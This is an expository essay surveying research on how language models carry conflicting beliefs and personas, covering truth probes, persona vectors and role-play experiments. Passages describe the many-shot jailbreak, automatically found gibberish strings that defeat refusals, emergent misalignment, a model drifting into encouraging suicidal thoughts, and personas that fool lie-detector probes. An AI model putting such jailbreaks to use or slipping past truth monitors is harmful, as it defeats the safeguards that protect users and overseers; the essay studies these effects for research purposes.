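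The kinds of statement that models retracted also suggest that the list has most effect where the model's first answer was not firm. Many were ambiguous or borderline, such as that Lima is in Ohio, where there is a city of that name, or that a violin is a string. Others involved rare words such as "nard" or technical terms from biology. These themes are a rough guide, since Claude Sonnet 4 proposed them and the researchers then grouped them by hand. The models were also small by current standards and dated from 2024 and early 2025, so stronger ones may well change their answers less.

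### The setting the model writes for

Instructions are the easiest way to change the views a model states. In *AuAu*, an authoritarian system prompt moved most models from disagreeing with authoritarian statements to agreeing with them, with the largest effects for Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3. This shows that the models follow instructions, as they do with many other roles. A shift in stated views is more informative when the prompt contains no opinion and only specifies what kind of text to write.

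*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) asked models which of two countries they preferred. In a neutral version, the model compared the two and stated its preference. In others, it did so in a news article, a Reddit post or a school essay. To test whether the exact wording mattered, the researchers repeated the whole experiment with paraphrased instructions on Llama 3.3 70B, the open model that had responded most to these settings. They asked about all 105 pairs of 15 countries on six traits in five settings, 20 times each with the order of the countries balanced, which gave 63,000 answers for each wording.

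Changing the setting shifted the preferences far more than paraphrasing the instructions did. This is better evidence than most of the other studies offer, because the same experiment measured both effects and repeated each question often enough to average out chance. Balancing the order of the countries also rules out a bias toward whichever comes first, so the result is unlikely to be an artefact of format.

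It is harder to say whether the model draws on different beliefs about countries in each setting. The Reddit setting gives no evidence that one country is better than another, so it passes that part of the relevance test. But the model may have been answering a slightly different question each time. The Reddit instruction was to write a post making the case for a country, while the neutral instruction was to compare two. The model may also have been predicting the opinions of an imagined poster, and it is odd for a news article to state a preference.

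A cleaner experiment would keep the task the same and change only the setting. One user could mention that they are about to write a Reddit post, another that they are working on a school essay, and both could then ask for a plain comparison of the same two countries. If the model's preferences still differed consistently between the two settings, the best explanation would be that the settings engage different beliefs.

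## Why one language model can carry several sets of beliefs

A language model can prefer one country when it writes a Reddit post and another when it writes a school essay because its pre-training text comes from a vast number of authors, who disagree about countries, diets, gods and the shape of the Earth. The model learns to predict the next word, and it can do that without deciding whom to believe. For example, the best prediction for a flat-Earth blog is that the next sentence will also assume a flat Earth.

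In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) built a miniature version of this situation, using an imaginary encyclopedia written by equal numbers of three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, even where the two contradict each other. Each article has a single author and lists ten things that author believes.

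Andreas generated 10,000 such articles and trained a small neural network to predict them, without labels showing who wrote each one. The network then wrote new articles, which contradicted one another as the encyclopedia's did. But 31 percent contained only things an A-type author would write, and 33 percent only things a B-type author would write. The other 36 percent mixed the two sets, as an O-type author would.

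The network had to infer the author's type from an article's opening to predict the rest. A simple classifier reading the network's internal activity at the fifth token identified the author type of new articles 98 percent of the time. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average state for A-type articles, it produced A-type text 89 percent of the time and O-type text the rest of the time.

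Andreas argues that we shouldn't expect the model as a whole to have a belief about a proposition in A's set that contradicts B's, because only the authors it imitates have beliefs. If a belief is a lasting disposition, that seems slightly too strong. The network has a lasting disposition to affirm the proposition in articles that open like an A-type author's and another to deny it in articles that open like a B-type author's, and an access table could give each disposition a row. These rows serve a different purpose from Lewis's two pictures of Princeton, which were both attempts to get Princeton right and which he revised when he noticed the clash. If the network settled the disagreement between A and B, it would predict the articles less well.

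Larger models separate viewpoints in ordinary prose too. Andreas gave a version of GPT-3 a story in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expects the ball and leaf to fall at the same rate. When it described Pat as someone who had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expects the ball to land first, and added that this expectation is wrong.

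### Weighing the possible authors

The idea behind the encyclopedia fits in one formula. The probability of an answer given a prompt is a sum over author types:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(type | prompt) × P(answer | type)

The first factor is the type's weight, which is how likely it is that an author of this type is writing, given the prompt. The second is how likely such an author is to give the answer.

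In the earlier question about knuckles, let p be the claim that cracking them does not cause arthritis. Suppose there are two types of author. Medical writers (A) start with a weight of 0.7 and assert p with probability 0.95. Collectors of household remedies (B) start with a weight of 0.3 and assert p with probability 0.10. The model then asserts p with probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10, or about 0.70.

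The prompt now includes the word "liniment", which is eight times as likely to appear in the collectors' texts as in the medical writers'. By Bayes' rule, B's weight grows eightfold relative to A's, so the ratio of A to B changes from 0.7:0.3 to 0.7:2.4. Dividing each by their total of 3.1 gives new weights of about 0.23 for A and 0.77 for B.

| Author type | Weight without "liniment" | Weight with "liniment" | Chance of asserting p |
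|---|---|---|---|
| A, medical writers | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.95 |
| B, collectors of remedies | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.10 |

The chance of hearing p is now 0.23 × 0.95 + 0.77 × 0.10, or about 0.29, so one word has changed the likely answer from yes to no. This is an almost pure case of activation, because the word is evidence only about who is writing, not about joints, and the last column of the table is the same as before. If the user leaves the word out of the next conversation, the chance goes back to 0.70.

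The formula also limits what a cue can do. A second, independent cue of the same strength would lower the chance of hearing p to 0.13, but no number of such cues could take it below 0.10, because that is how often the collectors assert it. A cue that only changes the weights can move the answer no further than the most extreme type, a limit that doesn't apply to new information about joints.

The model's own words also act as cues. Andreas notes that a language model doesn't begin a text committed to any set of beliefs, and that each word it samples adds information about the supposed author. Suppose two instances get the question without "liniment", and by chance one asserts p and the other denies it. The weight on medical writers rises from 0.70 to 0.96 in the first instance and falls to 0.11 in the second. The two then write like different people, although they began with the same weights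 and the same prompt. A tester who keeps asking within one conversation may therefore find a settled view that arose by chance, so the repetition test needs a fresh instance for each try.

*Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general form of the formula, in which the hidden variable can be any concept behind the text. The researchers had a model read stories and asked it after each sentence to rate how happy or sad the story was, from 0 to 10. In one story, the happiness rating dropped when the hero fell into a hole and recovered when he rescued some frightened creatures trapped further down. The researchers could predict the ratings from the model's internal activity and change them by adding a "happiness" pattern to it. Evidently the model was tracking something the text implied before anyone asked about it.

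In their version, the chance of an answer depends on the prompt as well as on the hidden concept. If a prompt reports a large new trial showing that cracked knuckles do become arthritic, medical writers will assert p less often, and the last column of the table changes. The general formula therefore covers both activation, where the prompt changes the probability of each hidden concept, and belief change, where it changes the chance of an answer given the concept. Someone who sees only the answers observes the product of these two factors, not each one separately.

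### What later training adds

Before releasing a language model, developers train it to favor some personas over others, such as a doctor over a quack. The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues treats each post-training example as evidence that updates the distribution over personas the language model learned in pre-training. If the developers reward a patient and accurate reply, personas that would have given such a reply gain weight, and rude or careless ones lose it.

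Suppose that post-training raises the medical writers' starting weight from 0.70 to 0.99. Without any cue, the model asserts p 94 percent of the time. One mention of liniment lowers that only to 89 percent. But the collectors still have some weight, and three independent cues of the same strength lower the figure to 24 percent. Marks and colleagues give a similar explanation of the many-shot jailbreak, a known way of defeating safety training. Someone fills the prompt with examples of an assistant agreeing to harmful requests, and the model then agrees to one that it would normally refuse. They read the examples as overwhelming evidence about which assistant the model is playing.

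Some of the best evidence for this account comes from training that changes a model's answers on seemingly unrelated subjects. In an experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and gave the number of US states as 38, for example. The training included nothing about the number of states, but a writer who uses the old bird names probably lived when there were 38. Giving such writers more weight in the model therefore makes their other beliefs more likely to appear in its answers.

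A fact in the prompt can have the same effect. Researchers trained another model to respond like the good Terminator of the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it behaved like that film's evil Terminator. The model's training was unusual, and the date is closely tied to the character. Still, a few words in the prompt were enough to replace one set of dispositions with an opposed one without any change to the weights.

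In Marks and colleagues' account, post-training narrows the distribution over possible Assistants but doesn't reduce it to a single coherent persona, and the conversation narrows it further. Even the format of a conversation is a cue. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the markers that normally show a user is speaking. Instead of writing a poem, it continued the text as though the request were a line in a programmer's data file, much as a model without post-training might.

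### Directions that switch a character on

The weights in the formula describe the model's behaviour, and something inside the network must serve the same function. While a model processes a token, its internal activity at each stage is a list of thousands of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Often a direction in that space corresponds to something recognisable, and the further the point lies along it, the more strongly the network represents that thing. Researchers can test whether a direction affects the output by steering, which means adding to the activity along that direction and seeing what changes.

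Andreas recounts an early example from 2017. Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit predicted with 92 percent accuracy whether a review was positive, and fixing that unit at its highest or lowest value made the network write positive or negative reviews.

Persona vectors are directions of this kind for character traits, such as malice or a tendency to flatter. Beckmann and Butlin call them gateway features. They think a model's weights encode a large repertoire of learned inferences, some of which contradict others, and that the position of the model's activity along a persona vector determines which inferences it uses. Their argument relies on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad behavior changes its answers to unrelated questions. For example, after researchers trained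 a model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files, it named Hitler when asked whom it would invite to dinner. They argue that training on file deletion can't plausibly have taught the model that answer, so the path to it must already have been in the weights. The training made that path accessible by pushing activity along the "evil" direction.

A language model processes text in successive layers. In steering experiments, pushing along a persona vector works in a narrow band of middle layers and has almost no effect in late ones. Beckmann and Butlin take this as a sign that the persona acts as an early switch, and does not merely adjust the tone of an answer the model has already formed. That seems right, but the switch could determine which inferences the model draws, or it could determine only what kind of speaker the model imitates and leave its own assessment of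 the facts unchanged. The steering results therefore don't settle whether a model's internal signals of truth change with the persona.

A prompt can move a model along these directions without further training. Marks and colleagues cite work in which system prompts and examples of a trait in the context window shifted activity along the same persona vectors as training did. We would expect this if prompts and training examples are both evidence about who is speaking.

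### The Assistant Axis

Most research on persona vectors has studied one trait at a time. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped many characters at once in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, from "consultant" and "teenager" to "ghost" and "hive". Under every prompt they asked the same 240 questions, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 answers per role. They used another model to discard answers in which the model hadn't taken on the role, then averaged the internal activity during the rest to get one point on the map for each role.

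They then looked for the directions along which these points differ most. In a space with thousands of dimensions, 4 to 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70 percent of the variation among roles. The direction with the most variation was nearly the same in all three models. Reviewers, evaluators and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and leviathans were at the other. The model's ordinary Assistant was 3 percent of the way in from the reviewers' end, but in the middle range on the other main directions.

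Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis a little differently, as the difference between a model's average activity as the ordinary Assistant and its average activity across all the roles. They steered along this axis while the models played 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer or researcher. Normally the models played these roles while still describing themselves as AI. A slight push away from the Assistant made them more likely to claim to be the character instead. A stronger push often produced a mystical, theatrical voice, whatever the role.

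A model's position on the axis also changes without steering. It stayed near the Assistant end in conversations about coding or practical tasks and moved away when users were in emotional distress or pressed the model to reflect on its own nature. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activity on the axis within a normal range mitigated this. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training puts models in a particular region of this space but "only loosely tethers them to it".

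Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment on how a persona lasts from one reply to the next. They used a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to present itself as a conscious being. They left the text unchanged and edited only the stored internal activity from the model's earlier replies, moving it about 15 percent towards the Assistant. Asked ten times who it was, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the edited one always called itself a language model. A model therefore picks up its current character partly from traces of its own earlier states. The result comes from one model and one conversation, and Beckmann and Butlin call it preliminary.

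Much of this structure seems to come from pre-training. Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis on Gemma before post-training and found nearly identical directions. This match is slightly weaker evidence than it sounds, because both versions were processing the same text, which the post-trained version had written. Steering provides better evidence. In models without post-training, steering along the axis mainly promoted helpful human types, such as coaches and consultants, and suppressed spiritual ones.

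These findings concern character more than belief. A model can play a ghost or a consultant and in both roles say that water boils at 100°C. On ordinary chat replies, the directions that separate the roles accounted for only 19 to 34 percent of the variation in internal activity, and the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the reply. A persona could change much of what a model says about itself without changing much of what it says about chemistry.

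Giving a model a role can sometimes change whether it answers a factual question. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a small study in which Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked about the square root of 27. When the system prompt told the model it was a preschool student, it said it didn't know and would rather play with blocks. When the prompt told it that it was a graduate student, or when there was no system prompt, it answered 3√3. The researchers traced the internal steps from "preschool student" to young children in general, then to speaking as a child, which strengthened a feature for "I don't know". When they amplified one of the role-play features threefold without the preschool prompt, the model said it was five when asked its age.

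Explicitly telling the model to be a preschooler changes the task, so the instruction is not an incidental cue, but the mechanism is still informative. The role boosted a competing response without erasing the square root or replacing it with a wrong one. The model had the answer but didn't use it, just as the friend who tried to switch on a computer during a power cut didn't use the knowledge that the power was out.

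### How the question selects the answer

So far, the cue has worked by changing who seems to be speaking. But the question can also change the answer while the apparent speaker stays the same. Suppose a text describes a red cup that Anna believes is blue. The right answer is "blue" if we ask what color Anna thinks the cup is, and "red" if we ask what color it is.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, looked for where open models keep the two answers apart. One possibility was that the network labels each colour as it reads it, one as Anna's belief and the other as fact. To test this, they copied a small slice of internal activity from one example into another. If the slice from a "red" example makes the model answer "red" on a "blue" example, that slice carries the colour.

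Steele and colleagues found two mechanisms. One, which they call a slot, holds the colour but not whose view it is. A slice fitted only to questions about belief moved the answers to questions about reality 87 to 95 percent of the way, depending on the model. The other mechanism, the router, operates where the model reads the question, and it selects which colour to report. Swapping the router's activity switched the answer from Anna's colour to the real one without bringing in any colour from the other example. They also found that belief and reality have separate routers. In two of the three models, the router for one kind of question had almost no effect on the other kind, and in the third the effect was 16 percent as large as the proper router's.

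This is close to a physical version of an access table. Both colours are available throughout, and the question determines which one the model gives. This may explain why a small change of wording, such as adding "in fact", could change a model's answer even though it has learned nothing new and is playing the same character. Steele and colleagues report that a companion paper finds the same arrangement for fictional, hypothetical and past situations.

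Two features of the experiment limit how far its result generalises. The colours came from the prompt, so it shows how a model selects among things it has just read, and the model's routers may or may not also select among beliefs from training. The test sentences also followed a few fixed templates with a small set of colours, which Steele and colleagues needed to rule out shortcuts. In a related task, a smaller version of one model did take a shortcut, partly repeating the most recent colour. It answered 87 percent of questions correctly, but its accuracy differed by 28 points depending on which colour came last.

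The form of a question matters even for a fact as ordinary as the colour of a banana. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a yes-or-no question: is the colour of a banana yellow? It said yes, and when they replaced "yellow" with "red", it said no. They found no clear evidence that the model recalls the banana's colour and compares it with the one in the question, although they had expected it to.

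Instead, the researchers found parts of the network that compare "banana" directly with the colour in the question. One group responds when the colour fits and pushes the answer towards yes, and another responds when it clashes and pushes the answer towards no. When the researchers replaced some of the internal signal for "yellow" with one for "red", the second group outweighed the first and the answer changed from yes to no, although the question still contained the word "yellow". Changing a no to a yes took a larger intervention. The researchers suggest that several checks may all have to succeed before the model accepts a statement, whereas a single clash is enough to reject it. Similarly, a person can see that 24 × 4 is not 1,023,331 without multiplying.

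The same groups were active when the model judged whether 18 + 5 is 23, again with no sign that it first did the sum. Kamath and colleagues conclude that models have distinct mechanisms for checking an answer and for producing one. So Claude seems to use different mechanisms to tell people that bananas are yellow and to confirm it when they say so.

The two routes agree about bananas. Where they disagree, a model could name the right figure when asked for it and still accept a wrong one, without any change of persona. Lucille likewise recognised a name that she couldn't produce. A tester who asks for a fact in one conversation and asks the model to confirm it in another may be comparing two mechanisms, so both questions should take the same form to isolate the effect of a cue. Kamath and colleagues examined only a few prompts on one model from 2024, and they don't establish how many kinds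 of statement these groups can check.

### Where the mixture picture fails

The banana example is a problem for the mixture-of-authors formula, which attributes different answers to different authors, because here one author reaches an answer in two ways. The formula also doesn't explain why a model would favour the first option in a list, since no group of writers believes something because it is listed first.

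Real models also infer authors less cleanly than the toy network. In a passage Andreas quotes, the narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, and GPT-3 continued that she always made it for them as a child. Neither a coherent author nor an O-type author with two firm sets of beliefs would write this. The model lost track of one person's story within three sentences. Current models rarely make such mistakes, but they do make other, stranger ones.

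Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model confirmed this in its private reasoning, but its reply first called the equation incorrect, then apologised and called it true. In a mixture, the model would sample one kind of speaker and stay with it, as the worked example did after its first answer. Marks and colleagues suspect that the model was combining two expectations, that the Assistant says no to suspiciously easy questions and that it is good at maths, like an actor given inconsistent stage directions. If they are right, the model was blending two characters into one speaker, which a weighted average of separate authors cannot represent.

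The preschooler was a blend too. It answered "I don't know" when asked for the square root of 27 but would give the square root of 25, because another feature, which tracks how hard a problem is, also contributed to "I don't know". Few real preschoolers know the square root of 25, so the model seems to have assembled this character from separate parts rather than imitated a type of author from its training data.

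Some prompts shift a model's behaviour without suggesting any author. Researchers have used automated search to find strings of near-gibberish that make open models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. Marks and colleagues doubt that these strings work by suggesting a more compliant assistant. They think the strings exploit a fault in the network, so that the model still plays the Assistant but plays it badly, as a drunk author might write a character badly. This is a reasonable defence of their view, but it means that a prompt can change a model's answers for reasons unrelated to whose beliefs the text suggests.

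One character's dispositions can influence a model's output even when another character is supposed to be speaking. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user promises to give Claude Sonnet 4.5 a pleasant task if a coin lands heads and a repugnant one if it lands tails. They stopped the message just before the result and had the model continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. The model without post-training was close to even on average across many versions of the test. A pure predictor of what different authors would write has no reason to favour heads in the user's sentence, so the Assistant's preferences had influenced text that was not the Assistant's.

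With enough author types, the formula also fits any pattern of answers, which is the weakness Egan warned of in access tables. Andreas invented the authors and so could identify the types in advance. For a real model, the closest thing so far to a list of types is a map of roles like that of Lu and colleagues, who compiled their 275 roles with the help of another language model.

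## Whether a model's internal signals of truth follow the cue

A persona could change only what a model says, or it could also change what the model represents as true while speaking. This difference matters for distinguishing activating a belief from pretending to hold one. Lewis accepted his picture of Princeton whenever he used it, whereas an actor playing Hamlet doesn't accept the plot. Researchers can look for this difference inside a language model, usually with a truth probe.

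To train a probe, researchers collect statements that are plainly true or false, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", and run each one through the model. They record the internal activity at one layer, often at the statement's last token, as a list of thousands of numbers. Then, without changing the model, they fit a weight for each number so that the weighted sum s is high for true statements and low for false ones. The expression 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns s into a probability that the statement is true.

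If the list had only two numbers, true statements might produce values near (3, 1) and false ones values near (1, 3). A probe that subtracts the second number from the first would score them 2 and −2, which correspond to 88 and 12 percent probabilities of being true. The probe receives only the numbers, not the statement, and measures how far the activity lies along one direction, as persona vectors do for character traits.

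### When a signal counts as a belief

A successful probe shows that something in the network differs between the true and false statements in one dataset. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for calling such a signal a belief, each of which a signal can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

A probe is accurate if its readings are mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because a model's true beliefs should help explain why it performs well. But accuracy is a weak test by itself, because in any set of settled facts, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to check online. One early probe scored above 80 percent on common facts, but its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such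 as "Paris is not the capital of France".

Coherence means that the readings are logically consistent with each other. If "the cup is to the right of the dog" reads as true, so should "the dog is to the left of the cup", and the denial of either should read as false. A tester can check this without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a coherent signal shouldn't mark both answers as true. Coherence alone doesn't show that a signal tracks truth, though, because many other properties are also coherent, including being what most Westerners believe.

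Uniformity means that the same probe works on cities, numbers, plants and everything else. It matters partly for a practical reason, which is that people most want to read a model's beliefs on questions they can't answer themselves. The evidence for uniformity is mixed. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction for truth differed between affirmative and negated sentences about cities. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that asking a model to judge whether a statement is correct, instead of just presenting it, changes the geometry of the probes. However, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple facts also worked on exam questions, and generally did better there than probes trained on exam questions.

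A model uses an internal truth signal if it relies on that signal when it works out what to write. A probe only reads the signal, so a tester has to change it to find out whether the model uses it. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella rather than a newspaper to someone going out in the rain. The tester pushes the model's internal activity for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and asks again. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using the signal.

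Herrmann and Levinstein left open whether a model's beliefs should also stay stable over a conversation, since nobody had good methods for studying this yet. Researchers have since taken up the question in experiments on cues.

### Opposite day

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked the truth signal in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They wrote yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, with "yes" correct as often as "no". They wrote in each answer in turn as the model's reply and recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the word "Yes" or "No". The probe could therefore measure how the model represented answers it would not have given itself.

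They summarised each set of questions with a margin score:

margin = sum over all questions of (score of the correct answer − score of the incorrect answer)

If "No" scores 2 and "Yes" scores −1.5 on the question about sound, that question adds 3.5 to the margin. If "No" later scores −1 and "Yes" scores 0.5, the question subtracts 1.5. A negative margin means the probe mostly scores wrong answers above right ones.

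In a warm-up conversation, the user announces that today is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer, and the model then answers two questions wrongly. The margin for general science questions shrank after the announcement and turned negative over the next turns. A probe for ethics flipped in the same way.

Gemma had presumably not come to believe that sound travels through a vacuum. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had learned to detect which answer fits the conversation, which in an ordinary conversation is also the true one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this problem with a game. The prompt states a secret number, 0 or 1, and the model should report it correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. With allies, the true number is always the expected answer, so a probe trained only on those conversations could have learned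 to detect either the truth or the expected answer.

Jayabahu scored the probes with AUROC, which measures how well a probe ranks cases. A perfect ranking scores 1, random guessing scores 0.5, and a ranking with every pair the wrong way round scores 0. For a model that always lied to rivals, the probe trained on allies scored 0.006 with rivals, as if the network's truth signal had been reversed. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activity, so the true number could still be read from it. This second probe had about twice as many training examples and may only have read a copy of the number in the prompt, but the first probe's failure was not evidence that the model had lost the truth.

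Lampinen and colleagues applied a similar remedy by retraining their probe on questions from both ordinary conversations and opposite day, always labelling answers by whether they were factually correct. The probe then had to rely on a signal that stayed the same when Gemma's answers flipped.

### Replayed conversations

They then gave Gemma two conversations it had not taken part in, presented as its own, and applied the retrained probe. In one, an AI discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras, the body's supposed energy centres, and ends by calling itself a god. In both, signals for general facts stayed roughly steady, while signals for questions about the conversation's topic inverted. For example, the probe at first rated an answer denying that the model has subjective experience as factual, but by the end it rated the answer claiming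 such experience as factual.

Gemma's own answers changed along with the signals. The table gives the share it answered correctly.

| Questions about | Before any conversation | After opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 12% | 95% | 95% |
| What kind of system the model is | 90% | 27% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 45% | 36% | not tested |
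| Chakras | 78% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The label "correct" is contestable for the consciousness questions because it assumes that Gemma has no experiences. The chakra conversation is better evidence because its questions have clearer answers, although Gemma got about a fifth of them wrong before the conversation began.

Several variations suggest that the signal depends on the role the model is playing. When two AIs argued over whether they were conscious, the signal swung back and forth with the side Gemma was voicing. When a user ended the chakra conversation by asking for a critical review and the model criticised its earlier claims, the signal moved much of the way back, but not all of it. Stories had far less effect than conversations. After Gemma appeared to have written a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun, its signals for questions on that topic barely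 moved. A story about a conscious language model named Gemma had a somewhat larger effect.

A conversation about consciousness that Gemma produced itself had a similar effect to one scripted by someone else. The effect seemed weaker in smaller models. The changes were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion version, though the smallest model may follow a long conversation less well. In Qwen3 14B, a model from Alibaba, the signals also flipped on opposite day, but it answered the consciousness questions at close to chance from the start, so there was no stable baseline for comparison.

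Lampinen and colleagues interpret the changes as role-play, not as a change in what the model knows. The quick reversals support this interpretation, because a lasting change of belief would not alternate with each speaker. But it is less clear what their retrained probe measures. It can no longer confuse truth with an answer the user has demanded, but it may still confuse it with whatever the current character accepts. The general facts don't help to separate truth from what the character accepts, because an AI that thinks it is a god still agrees that sound can't cross a vacuum. A better test would use a character who is sincerely wrong about settled facts.

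### Fifteen people from the past

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Benjamin Sturgeon, David Africa and Sid Black had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play ten historical figures, among them Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five generic types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as that an invisible aether transmits light. They matched these with 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Because all the statements are false, a probe that tracked only the facts would score both sets alike.

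They induced the characters with a detailed system prompt, with up to 32 questions and answers about the figure's life that never named the figure, and with two kinds of training. The first was fine-tuning on 300 answers in the figure's voice. The second, character training, is a more intensive method that also trains the model on a written account of the figure's outlook. The system prompt and the fine-tuning made Llama identify itself as the figure at least 98 percent of the time. With all 32 questions and answers, it did so half the time, more often for the famous figures than for the obscure ones.

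The cues moved the truth signal, but not enough to flip it from false to true. With the system prompt, false statements that the character would have believed rose by 0.86 relative to matching falsehoods on the probe's raw scale, and they scored higher for all 15 characters. With the 32 questions and answers, the gap was smaller, at 0.46. The believed statements still scored close to the other falsehoods and well below the truths.

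To compare the effects of training, Sturgeon and colleagues rescaled the readings so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Fine-tuning Llama on a character moved the period's falsehoods only 0.05 towards "true", to 0.43. Statements that were true both then and now scored 0.86.

For contrast, they produced emergent misalignment in the same model by training it on bad medical advice. Only 6 percent of its answers to open questions were misaligned, but statements that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible moved 0.28 towards "true", while neutral factual statements hardly moved.

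Sturgeon and colleagues also ran two of the belief-depth tests. They inserted each false claim as the model's previous reply, then either responded "Are you sure? Many experts disagree" or asked a question whose answer depends on the claim.

| Training given to Llama 3.3 70B | Movement towards "true" | Defended the claim when challenged | Used the claim in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
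| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The +0.12 for character training and the +0.28 are not strictly comparable, because the first comes from an earlier layer. At the later layer, the figure for character training was +0.20. Both character-training figures are relative to the matching falsehoods. Character training also made the model 37.5 percentage points more likely to deny modern truths that the figure's era rejected, so it seems to have changed more than the model's manner of speaking.

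The fine-tuned characters defended 65 percent of true statements from their period but only 14 percent of its false beliefs, often withdrawing a claim while still speaking as Darwin or Curie. They almost never defended falsehoods that the figure would have rejected. The misaligned model defended false claims of every kind, even harmless ones about musicians and places, so its 56 percent reflects a general tendency to defend falsehoods more than a particular view of history.

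Training can move the direction that separates true from false, which would make an old probe misleading. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice rotated this direction considerably, while fine-tuning on a character left it almost unchanged. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore retrained the probe for each trained model. They also scored the misaligned model with the original probe and found an equal or larger movement, so retraining the probe did not cause the result. The amount of training did not explain it either, since the misaligned models generally moved further than character models trained on as many examples.

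### Whether the studies conflict

At first sight, Gemma's truth signal follows the role and Llama's mostly doesn't. But the experiments also differed in that Lampinen and colleagues presented the answers as the model's own, while Sturgeon and colleagues put bare statements in the user's message. A model can treat a user's false statement as false while staying in its role. However, when Sturgeon and colleagues rescored the statements as part of the model's own turn, their results didn't change significantly.

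A modest change can invert the margin on a question where the model's scores for the right and wrong answers start close together. If the right answer starts at 0.54 on the rescaled measure and the wrong one at 0.46, moving each score 0.05 toward the other puts the wrong answer ahead. Sturgeon and colleagues measured a shift of that size after fine-tuning on a character. The same shift leaves answers that start at 0.9 and 0.1 far apart. Gemma's weaker starting score on chakras fits this explanation.

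Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) found in *Persona Perspectives* that whether the internal signal follows a persona also depends on the topic. They trained probes on uncontroversial statements from Wikipedia articles, without any persona, then gave Llama 3.1 8B a one-line instruction to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. On ordinary facts the probes stayed accurate, except for one type of probe whose accuracy fell from 97 to 88 percent under the conservative persona. On 360 statements about subjects such as election integrity and Covid-19, the probes' scores shifted with the persona. With no persona, the standard probe gave the claims that liberals tend to endorse a median 86 percent chance of being true. This rose to 98 percent under the liberal persona and fell well below 50 percent under the conservative one. Even so, many conservative claims still scored as untrue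 under the conservative persona. The model also rarely denied climate change when it spoke as a conservative, so its answers and its internal signal both resisted the persona on that topic.

Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that a persona rearranges how the model's concepts relate to one another. Without a persona, words that lay towards "liberal" were no more likely than others to lie towards "good". Under the liberal persona the two directions were closely linked, and under the conservative persona the relation reversed. If personas do this, a direction that a probe learned in one setting may mean something slightly different in another. However, the ordinary facts in their study have the same weakness as Lampinen's general questions. Democrats and Republicans agree on who directed *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so such facts can't show what the probe would do if the persona disagreed.

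*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, by Maximilian von Klinski and colleagues, tests three models, including Gemma 3 27B, with 15 personas that reject established facts, such as a flat-earther, an astrologer, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. The researchers judged every answer against the ordinary assistant's default belief, because users receive the same falsehood whether or not the character believes it. This standard counts an astrologer's sincere error as a lie, just like a deliberate deception, which suits a safety monitor better than a study of what models believe.

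The researchers tested eight earlier types of probe. Most separated the assistant's true answers from the personas' false ones well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But in this test the system prompt alone was enough to tell the answers apart, because only the false answers came with a persona. When the researchers placed both answers under the same persona prompt, the AUROCs of two of the better probes fell from 0.86 to 0.44 and from 0.90 to 0.33.

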